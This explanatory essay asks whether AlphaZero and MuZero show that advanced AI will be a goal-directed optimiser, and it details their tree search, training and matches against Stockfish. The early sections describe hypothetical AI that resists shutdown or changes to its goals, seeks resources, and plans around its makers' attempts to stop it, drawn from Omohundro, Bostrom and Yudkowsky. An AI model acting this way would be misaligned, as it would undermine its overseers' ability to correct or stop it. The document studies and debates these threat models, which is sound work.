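# AlphaZero and MuZero as evidence about whether advanced AI will be a goal-directed optimiser

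## The optimiser picture of AI and the dispute about it

AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in 2017 by playing against itself, and beat a leading program in each game. MuZero followed two years later and reached a similar strength without being given the rules to use in planning. Each program combines a neural network that learns from experience with a search procedure that engineers wrote. People who argue about the risks of AI often cite the two programs to support opposite conclusions.

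The optimiser picture is the theory that advanced AI will choose its actions by searching a broad model of the world for what best achieves an objective. Much of the worry about AI depends on this theory. If such a system's objective differed slightly from what its makers wanted, it would look for effective means to the wrong end and plan around its makers' attempts to stop it. Critics reply that capable AI can just as well consist of many systems that perform limited tasks and pursue nothing beyond them. AlphaZero searches and compares outcomes much as the optimiser picture describes, but it only plays board games.

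### How a program learns a board game

An engineered program such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, contains knowledge that people wrote down, including how much a rook is worth and how bad an exposed king is. A neural network stores its knowledge in numbers called weights, often many millions of them. The network takes in the position as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds these in successive layers according to its weights, and outputs other numbers, which are meaningless if the weights are random.

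Training changes the weights. Suppose the network gives a position 0.2, on a scale where +1 stands for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the player to move then wins. The forecast was off by 0.8, so the squared error is 0.64. Calculus yields the slope of that error for each weight, meaning how fast the error would rise or fall if the weight changed slightly. The training program then moves every weight a little way downhill:

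new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over millions of positions. The network's forecasts become accurate, although nobody has specified what makes a position good, and nobody can easily work this out from the weights afterwards.

In chess, the reward is the game result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It is the number that training is meant to increase. A policy is a function from a situation to a probability for each available action, such as 60% for a knight move and 25% for castling. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. A position that leads to a win 70% of the time, a draw 20% and a loss 10% has a value of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. A model is whatever the system uses to predict what follows from an action, whether a given set of rules or a learned network.

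A program with these parts can choose a move in two ways. It can play the move to which its policy gives the highest probability, or it can search, which means using the model to try out moves, scoring the resulting positions with the value function, and choosing a move by comparing the scores. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one path at a time and devotes most of its computation to the promising branches.

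Gradient descent is a separate optimisation from any search that the finished program runs. It adjusts a network's weights to reduce error, and it ends when training ends. A network that classifies handwritten digits is the product of a great deal of optimisation but, as far as anyone can tell, optimises nothing when it classifies a digit. Deep Blue did search through enormous numbers of chess positions as it played, using an evaluation that people had largely written by hand. Training a network to win therefore does not by itself establish that the trained network searches for ways to win. It might, and a trained network that runs an optimisation process nobody programmed into it is called a mesa-optimiser, but showing that a network is one requires separate evidence.

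### The case for the optimiser picture

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. He argued that almost all of them will then protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how desirable it is. His opening example is a chess robot that resists being switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general argument that systems with very different goals will converge on seeking survival and resources, because these help with almost any final goal. This is usually called instrumental convergence.

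Both arguments start with a system that already has a goal and plans well for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued that capable AI would be such a system in a long written exchange in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a researcher who was more hopeful about making AI safe. When they published the transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his points as the main one, because he chooses his arguments to address the other person's doubts. His points are therefore best read as replies to Ngo.

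He replied that solving a hard problem means searching for a plan whose result in the world would score highly on some measure. Because the world is complicated, even a simple measure may require a very complicated plan. One could try to replace the search with a rulebook of the form "if you observe this, do that", but a rulebook that worked would need an unmanageable number of entries.

Ngo asked whether a planner might be harmless if it only wrote its plans down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but he argued that its outputs would still be dangerous, because which actions lead to more paperclips is a fact about the world, and some of those actions kill people. He granted that a planner built to solve only hypothetical problems would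 be somewhat safer. But he said it would become the dangerous system, with no internal change, if someone gave it the actual situation as its "hypothetical".

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post that paraphrases a later conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, restates the idea using a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. The post argues that most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan will not respect them by accident. On this account, the problem is present in the list before any agent chooses a plan.

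None of this yet shows that training would produce a general searcher. For that, Yudkowsky argued that a difficult task contains many subproblems, and that gradient descent will find a few shared patterns that solve all of them more easily than a separate solution for each. Similarly, he said, nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also producing something close to a driver of blue cars. He also accepted that a system can pursue goals without its internal workings looking like search. When a cat misses a mouse, many parts of its brain are adjusted. Those parts later work as plain pattern lookups, but they all help the cat catch mice because of the history that shaped them. He thought humans do more explicit searching than cats, and that this partly explains why humans have spaceships.

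Yudkowsky doubted that the first dangerous AI would look exactly like GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, partly because an operator can run MuZero at a greater search depth but cannot do that with GPT-3. He expected trouble from systems that operators can make stronger by turning up a setting. But he also thought it plausible that an "Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" could direct the search of a superhuman theorem-prover that was not agentic at all, though he objected that proving theorems would not be enough to save the world from other people's AI.

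The weak point is the claim about what training finds first. Yudkowsky supported it with analogies to cars, cats and human evolution, and acknowledged that he did not know how to convey the understanding behind them. A reader who does not share his intuition therefore has little to check.

### Intelligence with less agency

In the dialogue, Ngo argued that AI could come to understand the world far better than people do while being much less agentic, by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and pursuing them over long periods. He said humans combine the two because evolution selected people for survival and for power within the tribe, and hardly at all for science. Training on mathematics or prediction applies different pressures. He pointed to GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but became incoherent when it ran for long. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 consisted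 of memorised shallow patterns and would not scale to general intelligence in that form.

A commenter under the Wentworth post, evidently Ngo, made a sharper objection. The argument clearly fails if "cure cancer" is replaced throughout with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", since chess programs win without seeking resources. He was willing to concede that it works if the replacement is "take over the galaxy". The argument is otherwise worded identically in both cases, so something else must determine where danger begins, and the post does not explain what. Another commenter suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Others objected that a sufficiently powerful optimiser would be dangerous even at chess, for instance by drugging the grandmaster. The reply was that everyone agrees about arbitrarily powerful optimisers, and that the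 important question is how agentic the *first* AI that can do a given task will be.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued from how AI is developed. He observed that studies of very advanced AI tend to treat it as a mind inside a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Actual AI systems are products of research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Translation, for example, could become superintelligent and stay safe. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI could speed up its own progress through many tools used by many people, without any single system rewriting itself. On this view, general intelligence belongs to the whole set of services, which includes the service of developing new ones. Agents are one class of product within that set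 and don't drive progress.

Drexler argued against the optimiser picture using one of its own premises, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a highly intelligent system can have a bounded goal, one limited in time and resources, and surviving and accumulating resources would do little to help it achieve that goal. He also argued that strong optimisation for a bounded task narrows what a system does. This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's expectation about red and blue cars, and the two forecasts can only be tested against trained systems. Drexler still listed ways in which such services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build, and said that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour needed further study.

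Another route to the optimiser picture runs through mathematics. Expected utility theory tells an agent to choose the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. Coherence arguments support the theory by showing what deviation costs. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a penny for each swap and end up holding what they started with, three pennies poorer. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, described the general result: anyone who departs from the theory is following a strategy that some other strategy never does worse than and in at least one situation certainly beats. It is tempting to conclude that a highly capable AI, which would not leave pennies on the table, must be maximising some utility function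 and must therefore be pursuing a goal.

The last step fails. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* sets out Shah's reasoning that any history of behaviour is coherent under some utility function, namely one that rates that history above every other. For example, a chess program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order perfectly maximises expected utility if the history in which it does so has utility 1 and all others have utility 0, even if it loses every game. Coherence therefore excludes no behaviour and cannot distinguish goal-directed behaviour from any other kind.

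Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) argued that coherence arguments show a pressure towards such behaviour. This is compatible with Shah's point that mathematics alone does not prove a capable system will be goal-directed. How strong the pressure is, and on which systems, is an empirical question.

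### Whether tools give way to agents

Even if harmless services are possible, people may not keep using them. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, but the reasoning also applies to Drexler's services wherever they leave decisions to people. Karnofsky's model of a safe AI was Google Maps, which calculates the route that scores best and displays it, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result.

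Gwern's economic objection is that the human becomes the bottleneck. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the rest can make the system more than twice as fast. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human once added a good deal of strength by choosing among the program's suggestions, but from around 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

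Gwern also held that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever actions help, for instance by choosing which data to learn from or how long to compute. He states that this argument holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

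Gwern has been proved right that companies would build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. But Gwern's essay uses "agent" broadly enough to include a network that merely chooses which parts of an image to process closely, and such a network has no plans for the world. Drexler counts agents among his AI services, but denies that competition gives people much reason to hand *strategic* decisions to AI. A firm can automate every trade and still decide for itself what business it is in. Gwern's argument makes it very likely that AI systems will act, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that they will pursue one broad objective.

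### Five features that can come apart

The optimiser picture combines several properties, and the dispute is easier to follow when they are separated. None of these writers uses the division below, which is only for comparison. An *objective* is something by which the system scores outcomes. A *model* lets it predict the results of its actions. *Search* means that it compares possible plans by their predicted results before it acts. *Reliability* means that it keeps pursuing the objective in unfamiliar situations and against opponents who try to disrupt it. *Scope* is how much of the real world its model and its actions cover.

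Systems exist with almost any mixture of these features. A route planner has an objective, a model and search, but its scope is limited to the road network. GPT-3 was trained on text about nearly everything, which gives it a kind of wide scope, but no one wrote a search procedure into it. The cat in Yudkowsky's example catches its mouse in many different surroundings, mostly without comparing plans. A chess network that plays directly from its policy learned its moves from a reward, but may contain nothing that represents winning as a goal. Defenders of the optimiser picture can accept all these cases. They predict that the features will increasingly occur together as tasks get harder, while Drexler and Ngo predict that developers can keep some of them separate even on much harder tasks. A program that has three of the features is therefore weak evidence about the other two, unless someone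 can show why they would occur together.

Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo, which learned first from human games and then by playing itself, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games in October 2017, and that December AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. In November 2019 DeepMind presented MuZero, which learned its own model of each game and also played Atari video games. AlphaZero and MuZero lie between an engineered program like Deep Blue and the system that the optimiser picture describes. Their knowledge of good play comes from training, whereas Deep Blue's mostly did not. But engineers wrote the procedure that compares possible futures and defined what counts as winning, and the programs plan only within games.

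## How AlphaZero chooses a move and learns

### An engineered chess program

In 2016 the strongest chess programs still had the same general design as Deep Blue. One of them was Stockfish, which won that year's Top Chess Engine Championship and later became AlphaZero's opponent. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They described Stockfish's parts in detail to show how many of them AlphaZero did without.

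Stockfish judged a position by adding up features that people had chosen. These included the material on the board, the mobility of the pieces, the pawn structure, the safety of the king and the possession of both bishops. Each feature had a weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and the evaluation was the weighted sum

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

where φ₁(s) is the amount of the first feature in position s and w₁ is its weight. Suppose that White is a pawn up (worth 1), has both bishops (0.5) and has one weak pawn (−0.2). The evaluation is then 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 pawns in White's favour.

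A sum like this can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just captured a protected pawn, the sum puts White a pawn ahead, although Black can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore ran a small extra search that played out any pending captures and checks, and evaluated the position only once it was quiet.

The main search was a form of minimax, which assumes that each side will choose whatever is best for itself and works backwards from the end of each line of play. Alpha-beta pruning makes this much faster. Suppose the program, playing White, has found a move worth +0.3 and is now examining another. The first reply it considers leaves White at −0.5. Black can choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −0.5, and the program can drop it without examining other replies.

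That shortcut never changes the answer. Stockfish also used many shortcuts that could change it, and these relied on knowledge of chess. One let a player pass, then cut the branch if passing already left that player well off, on the assumption that a real move would be better still. The assumption fails when every available move would worsen the player's position, so the developers added rules to recognise such positions. Other rules searched further after a check, searched less after an unpromising move, and tried captures of valuable pieces early. An opening book supplied the first moves, and precalculated tables gave perfect play once six or sometimes seven pieces remained.

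Aske Plaat's textbook on game-playing programs, *Learning to Play*, traces the combination of search with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Such a program has an objective, a model and search, as the five features define them, and people supplied all three.

### The network and the tree search

AlphaZero replaced the handcrafted evaluation, and the rules about which moves to examine first, with a single neural network:

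(p, v) = f(s)

The network takes in a position s and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v, an estimate of the final result for the player to move, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is therefore both a policy and a value function. In chess, the input is 119 eight-by-eight grids of numbers, which mark where each kind of piece stands now and stood in the seven preceding positions, along with facts such as castling rights. The network gives a probability for each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest.

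The probabilities and the value guide a Monte Carlo tree search, for which Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give step-by-step pseudocode. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree that earlier simulations have built. At every position on the way, the program selects the move with the highest score:

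Q + c × p × √(parent visits) / (1 + visits)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. p is the prior probability the network gave the move when the search added the position to its tree. "Visits" is the number of times the search has tried the move from this position, and "parent visits" is the total for all moves from the position. The engineers chose the constant c.

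The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rated highly or that the search has rarely visited. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus by increasing the denominator, while visits to other moves slowly raise it again by increasing the numerator.

Eventually the simulation reaches a leaf, a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds it and runs the network on it once to get priors for the moves from there and a value v. If the game has ended, the program instead uses the exact result given by the rules. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older versions of the method, which estimated the value of a leaf by finishing the game with random moves.

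The program then carries the value back along the path to the starting position. It reverses the sign at each step, because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. For every move on the path it increases the visit count by one and updates the average:

new Q = old Q + (value − old Q) / visits

If a move had a Q of 0.1 after four visits and the fifth returns −0.4, the new Q is 0.1 − 0.5/5 = 0. The next simulation uses the updated scores and may therefore take a different path. In a match, once the program has run all its simulations for a turn, it plays the move with the most visits. The visit count is steadier than Q, since a move can have a high Q after a single lucky visit.

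AlphaZero averages the evaluations in its search tree, even though one good reply can refute a move. Silver and colleagues explain in the preprint that a neural network sometimes badly misjudges a position. Minimax passes the largest errors up to the top of the tree, because a wildly overrated position looks like the best one available, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions. The average also moves towards the minimax answer as the search goes on, since most of the later simulations follow the strong replies.

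The search never completely stops trying any move. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one with a 60% chance of winning and the other with 40%. Under AlphaZero's formula, the share of plays on the worse machine shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of plays, but never reaches zero.

### Ten simulations worked through

Suppose a position offers three moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that simulations beginning with A always return a value of 0.1, those beginning with B 0.4, and those beginning with C −0.2. In a real search these values would change as the tree grew deeper. Let c be 1.25, and let Q be 0 for an unvisited move. The evaluation of the starting position counts as one parent visit, because otherwise the square root would be zero at first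 and all three moves would tie.

In the first simulation, A scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √1 / 1 = 0.75, B scores 0.375 and C scores 0.125, so the program tries A. In the second, the parent has two visits and A has one. A's score is now 0.1 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √2 / 2 = 0.630, which is still higher than B's 0.530. The table continues the calculation.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
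|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.125 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.530 | 0.177 | A | 2, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.217 | B | 2, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.775 | 0.250 | B | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.659 | 0.680 | 0.280 | B | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.306 | A | 3, 3, 0 |
| 7 | 0.596 | 0.648 | 0.331 | B | 3, 4, 0 |
| 8 | 0.630 | 0.612 | 0.354 | A | 4, 4, 0 |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.625 | 0.375 | B | 4, 5, 0 |
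| 10 | 0.574 | 0.598 | 0.395 | B | 4, 6, 0 |

The program would have chosen A if it had played straight from its network, but after ten simulations it chooses B. The network gave B only half the probability it gave A, but B's bonus grew while the search was visiting A, and the first visit to B returned a better value. C has not yet been visited. If the search continues, C gets its first visit in the nineteenth simulation, and its poor value then brings its score back down.

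The search has produced a better policy than the one it started from. Picking moves at random with the network's probabilities would give an average value of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.16, while using the search's proportions of 40%, 60% and 0% would give 0.28. This gain depends on the leaf values being roughly right. If the network's estimates of the positions after B were much too high, the search would replace a good move with a bad one.

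The search also changes course in real games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the fuller account of AlphaZero that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2018, shows the search tree from one game at stages between a hundred and a million simulations. The search explores advancing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually advances a different pawn to d5.

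### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero starts from random weights and plays games against itself, running a search of 800 simulations before every move for both sides. During training it chooses moves at random in proportion to their visits, rather than always playing the most visited one, so in the example it would play B 60% of the time and A 40%. It also adds random noise to the priors at the starting position of each search, so that the search sometimes tries moves to which the network gives low priors.

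Each position from these games supplies two lessons. One is the final result z for the player who was to move. The other is π, the list of proportions in which the search visited the moves. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. The last term is meant to keep the network's weights, θ, from growing too large. It is the sum of their squares multiplied by a small constant c, which is unrelated to the c in the search formula.

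The middle term compares the network's probabilities, p, with the search's proportions, π. It is the sum of each proportion in π multiplied by the logarithm of the corresponding probability in p, with the sign reversed. In the example, the search gave A, B and C proportions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, while the network gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the term is −0.4 × log 0.6 − 0.6 × log 0.3 = 0.93. It would fall to its minimum of 0.67 if the network's probabilities matched the search's proportions. Gradient descent therefore raises the network's probability for B and lowers those for A and C.

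The next time a similar position arises, the search starts with a better prior, so it wastes fewer simulations on A and can look further into the lines that follow B. It therefore tends to find a still better policy, and the network learns from that policy in turn. This process, called amortised search, stores part of the search's results in the network's weights, so the network can later give a similar answer without searching.

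AlphaZero learns from the results of finished games, which are determined by the rules and not by its own estimates. If it learned only from those estimates, it could reinforce its mistakes. Early in training, the value estimates are presumably easiest to correct in positions near the end of a game, where the result depends on few further moves. Once these are accurate, searches from earlier positions can use them, and the estimates for those positions can improve in turn.

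Training in chess took about nine hours and 44 million games, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate the games, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the work of those four hours. Silver and colleagues report that repeated training runs reached similar strength, so one lucky set of random starting weights is unlikely to explain the success.

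AlphaZero's method was slightly simpler than its predecessor's. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a newer one won more than 55% of the games between them. AlphaZero updates a single network continually. AlphaGo Zero also used the symmetry of the Go board, where every position has eight equivalent rotations and reflections. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero doesn't use symmetry in any of its three games.

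### What the search approximates

The engineers devised the selection formula by hand, with loose inspiration from the mathematics of slot-machine problems. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, then showed that it closely follows the solution to a well-defined optimisation problem. One looks for the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(p, y)

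where the sum runs over the moves a. The first part is the average value that the policy would obtain, according to the search's estimates. The second is a penalty for departing from the network's prior p. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when y equals p, and it becomes infinite if y gives no probability to a move that p considers possible.

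The factor λ determines how much the penalty matters. For K possible moves and N visits it is

λ = c × √N / (K + N)

which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In the example it is 0.30 after ten simulations and would be 0.04 after 800. When the search has little evidence, the solution stays close to the network's habits. As evidence accumulates, it relies more and more on the estimated values.

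Grill and colleagues first prove that each simulation adds its visit to the move for which an extra visit would increase the objective fastest. They then prove that the selected move never has more than its share of visits under the exact solution, so the visit proportions keep moving towards that solution. If the exact solution stayed fixed during the search, each move's proportion would differ from it by at most (K − 1) / (K + N), which is about 3.5 percentage points with 30 legal moves and 800 simulations.

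The approximation is already close in the small example. After ten simulations, the exact solution gives A, B and C about 39%, 55% and 5%, and the visit proportions are 38%, 54% and 8%. These proportions include one extra visit to each move, which Grill and colleagues add to avoid dividing by zero. Frankston and Howard interpret the exact solution as essentially the policy under which all the moves would have equal selection scores. The search moves towards this policy by repeatedly visiting the move with the highest score, which lowers that score.

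Visit counts approximate the exact solution poorly when simulations are few. If the search finds an excellent line late, it needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. With ten visits, the counts can only represent probabilities in multiples of 10%. A move that the search never tries, such as C, cannot gain probability in training, however good it is. Grill and colleagues built a variant of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and found that it reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks, especially when simulations were few.

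Frankston and Howard went further and used the exact solution at every position in the tree. Their search distributes its simulations according to the network's priors and does not redirect them as results come in. Each simulation is less well targeted, but the computer can evaluate large batches of positions at once. In Othello, Connect-4 and Dots-and-Boxes, this method trained networks of the same quality in roughly a third of the time.

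AlphaZero is an explicit optimiser in the sense that it has an identifiable procedure for comparing lines of play by a score. The procedure maximises a compromise between estimated value and the network's learned move probabilities, which count for less the longer the program searches. Even with unlimited time, Q would rest partly on the network's own estimates, so whether the program is aiming at victory is a separate question.

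### The matches against Stockfish

In the 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish that DeepMind reported in 2017, each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them as White, drew 72 and lost none. It searched 80 thousand positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. In shogi, AlphaZero beat the leading program, Elmo, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and in Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

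The chess result drew complaints at once. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, set out his in a statement printed in full in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. He said that much work had gone into making Stockfish decide when to spend extra time on a critical move, and that a fixed minute per move made this work useless. The version used was a year old, and it ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing the positions it had already analysed. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected to the hardware, saying that Stockfish had in effect been playing on a laptop against Google's supercomputer.

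DeepMind answered most of these points with a larger match, published in December 2018. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, the same number as in the computer championship. It also had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions and access to endgame tables, according to Albert Silver's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018), an article for the chess site ChessBase.

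AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Romstad was right that the share of draws would rise: it went from 72% in the first match to 84%. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64% to a little over 57%. Several conditions changed at once, so nobody can say how much each mattered, but the first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead.

DeepMind also ran matches from common human openings, from the openings of the 2016 championship, and against a newer development version of Stockfish. AlphaZero won every match. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White when it had a strong opening book, but still lost that match. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero randomised its opening moves slightly in those games, because two predictable programs would otherwise have repeated the same game,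 and that this caused some of its losses.

The hardware objection has no fully satisfactory answer, because Stockfish could not use the chips AlphaZero ran on, and AlphaZero would have been far too slow on ordinary processors. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) compare each of its four chips to a high-end graphics card that anyone could buy. "Supercomputer" was therefore an exaggeration for the hardware AlphaZero used to play, though a fair description of what it used in training.

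AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Better judgement can evidently replace a large amount of search. But in the 2017 tests AlphaZero still grew stronger with more thinking time, and gained more from it than Stockfish did. The number of simulations is therefore the kind of setting that worried Yudkowsky.

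The learned evaluation also changed how the program played. A handcrafted evaluation begins by counting pieces, whereas AlphaZero often gave up pieces for advantages that appeared much later. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who studied thousands of its games, saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in them, and said that traditional programs could drift when there was nothing concrete to calculate. AlphaZero runs a search for each move, and a good value function could make its moves give this impression without any lasting plan.

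### Chess engines since AlphaZero

After these matches, Stockfish adopted a learned evaluation itself, in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes a small neural network, first developed for shogi programs, that ordinary processors can run quickly. Stockfish's developers kept the alpha-beta search and used the network to evaluate the positions it reached, so programs like AlphaZero did not simply displace programs like Stockfish.

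They trained the network on the evaluations that moderately deep searches had given to millions of positions. It therefore learned to predict roughly what evaluation a search would give, without running the search. This is amortised search again, although of a different search. Later versions also learned from data produced by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

Stockfish kept its handcrafted evaluation alongside the network for a while. According to Stockfish's documentation, as quoted in a Lichess forum post, the old evaluation is about 250 points weaker on the Elo scale, which measures chess strength. A player with that lead over an opponent can expect to score about 81% of the points in their games. The developers removed the old evaluation from the code in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

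Stockfish is still the leading chess program in 2026. Its developers say that Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware. They also say that Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over Stockfish 18 in their own tests and regularly takes first place in engine championships. At the time of Stockfish 16, its opponent in most of the major finals was Leela Chess Zero.

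The two designs are now more alike, since both use a learned network to evaluate positions within a search that people wrote. Stockfish's network is much smaller and faster, and it examines far more positions than a program of AlphaZero's type. In the 2018 match, AlphaZero played a version of Stockfish with a handcrafted evaluation, so the result cannot show which kind of search is better when both programs use learned evaluation.

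### What people wrote and what training supplied

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of a game except its rules. That fairly describes how it learned chess strategy, but people built a good deal else into the program.

| Part of the program | Stockfish in 2016 | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Written by people | Written by people |
| What counts as winning | Written by people | Written by people |
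| Search procedure | Written by people, with much chess knowledge | Written by people, for board games in general |
| Which moves to examine first | Handwritten rules, helped by shallower searches | Learned, then revised by the search |
| Value of a position | Handcrafted features with tuned weights | Learned |
| Openings and endgames | Prepared book and precalculated tables | Learned |

AlphaZero relies on the rules more than the phrase "except its rules" suggests, because they give its search a perfect model of the game. The program can compute exactly which position follows from any move, whether the game is over, and who has won. MuZero later had to learn a substitute for this model. Silver and colleagues also list some smaller pieces of knowledge used in AlphaZero. The network's inputs and outputs have the shape of the board, the amount of random noise depends on how many legal moves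 a game typically offers, and chess and shogi games that go on too long count as draws.

The engineers also chose the reward, the loss, the size and structure of the network, the selection formula and its constant, and the number of simulations. Most of these settings stayed the same for chess, shogi and Go, which is good evidence that they contain little knowledge of any particular game. But they do contain a lot of knowledge about how to plan in two-player games with fixed rules and no hidden information.

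AlphaZero learned to estimate move probabilities and position values through training, and it found the most popular human openings by itself. The procedure that uses these estimates to compare possible futures is ordinary code, which gradient descent did not change.

AlphaZero's developers built its tree search themselves, so the search is no evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation that gradient descent would arrive at general patterns of search. AlphaZero does show that when people wanted the strongest possible play, they found it worthwhile to build an explicit optimiser around a learned network. The developers of the best chess programs were still doing so in 2026.

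## MuZero: planning in a model the program has learned

AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game as its model. For most practical tasks, such as controlling a robot, nobody can supply rules that predict exactly what each action will do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's kind of tree search but learns a model to use in place of the rules.

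Unlike MuZero's model, which doesn't predict pixels, earlier learned models were usually trained to predict the next observation, such as every pixel of the next video frame. Most pixels are irrelevant to the score, so these models used much of their capacity on detail that didn't matter. On Atari video games, a standard test, programs with such models did much worse than programs that learned a policy or value function directly, without a model.

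### Three networks in place of the rules

MuZero divides its work among three networks:

s₀ = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The representation network, h, turns what the program has observed into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. In Atari games, the observations are the last 32 frames of the screen and the actions that led to them, and the hidden state consists of 256 grids of six by six numbers. The dynamics network, g, takes a hidden state s and a possible action a, and outputs a predicted reward r and the next hidden state s′. Like AlphaZero's single network, the prediction network, f, outputs a policy p and a value v, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board.

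To choose an action, MuZero runs h once on the real situation and uses the result as the root of its search tree. Each simulation moves down the tree using almost the same selection formula as AlphaZero. When it reaches an action the search has not tried, it runs g to get a reward and a new hidden state, then f to get action probabilities and a value for that state. The simulations move only between hidden states, and the real game advances only when the program has picked an action.

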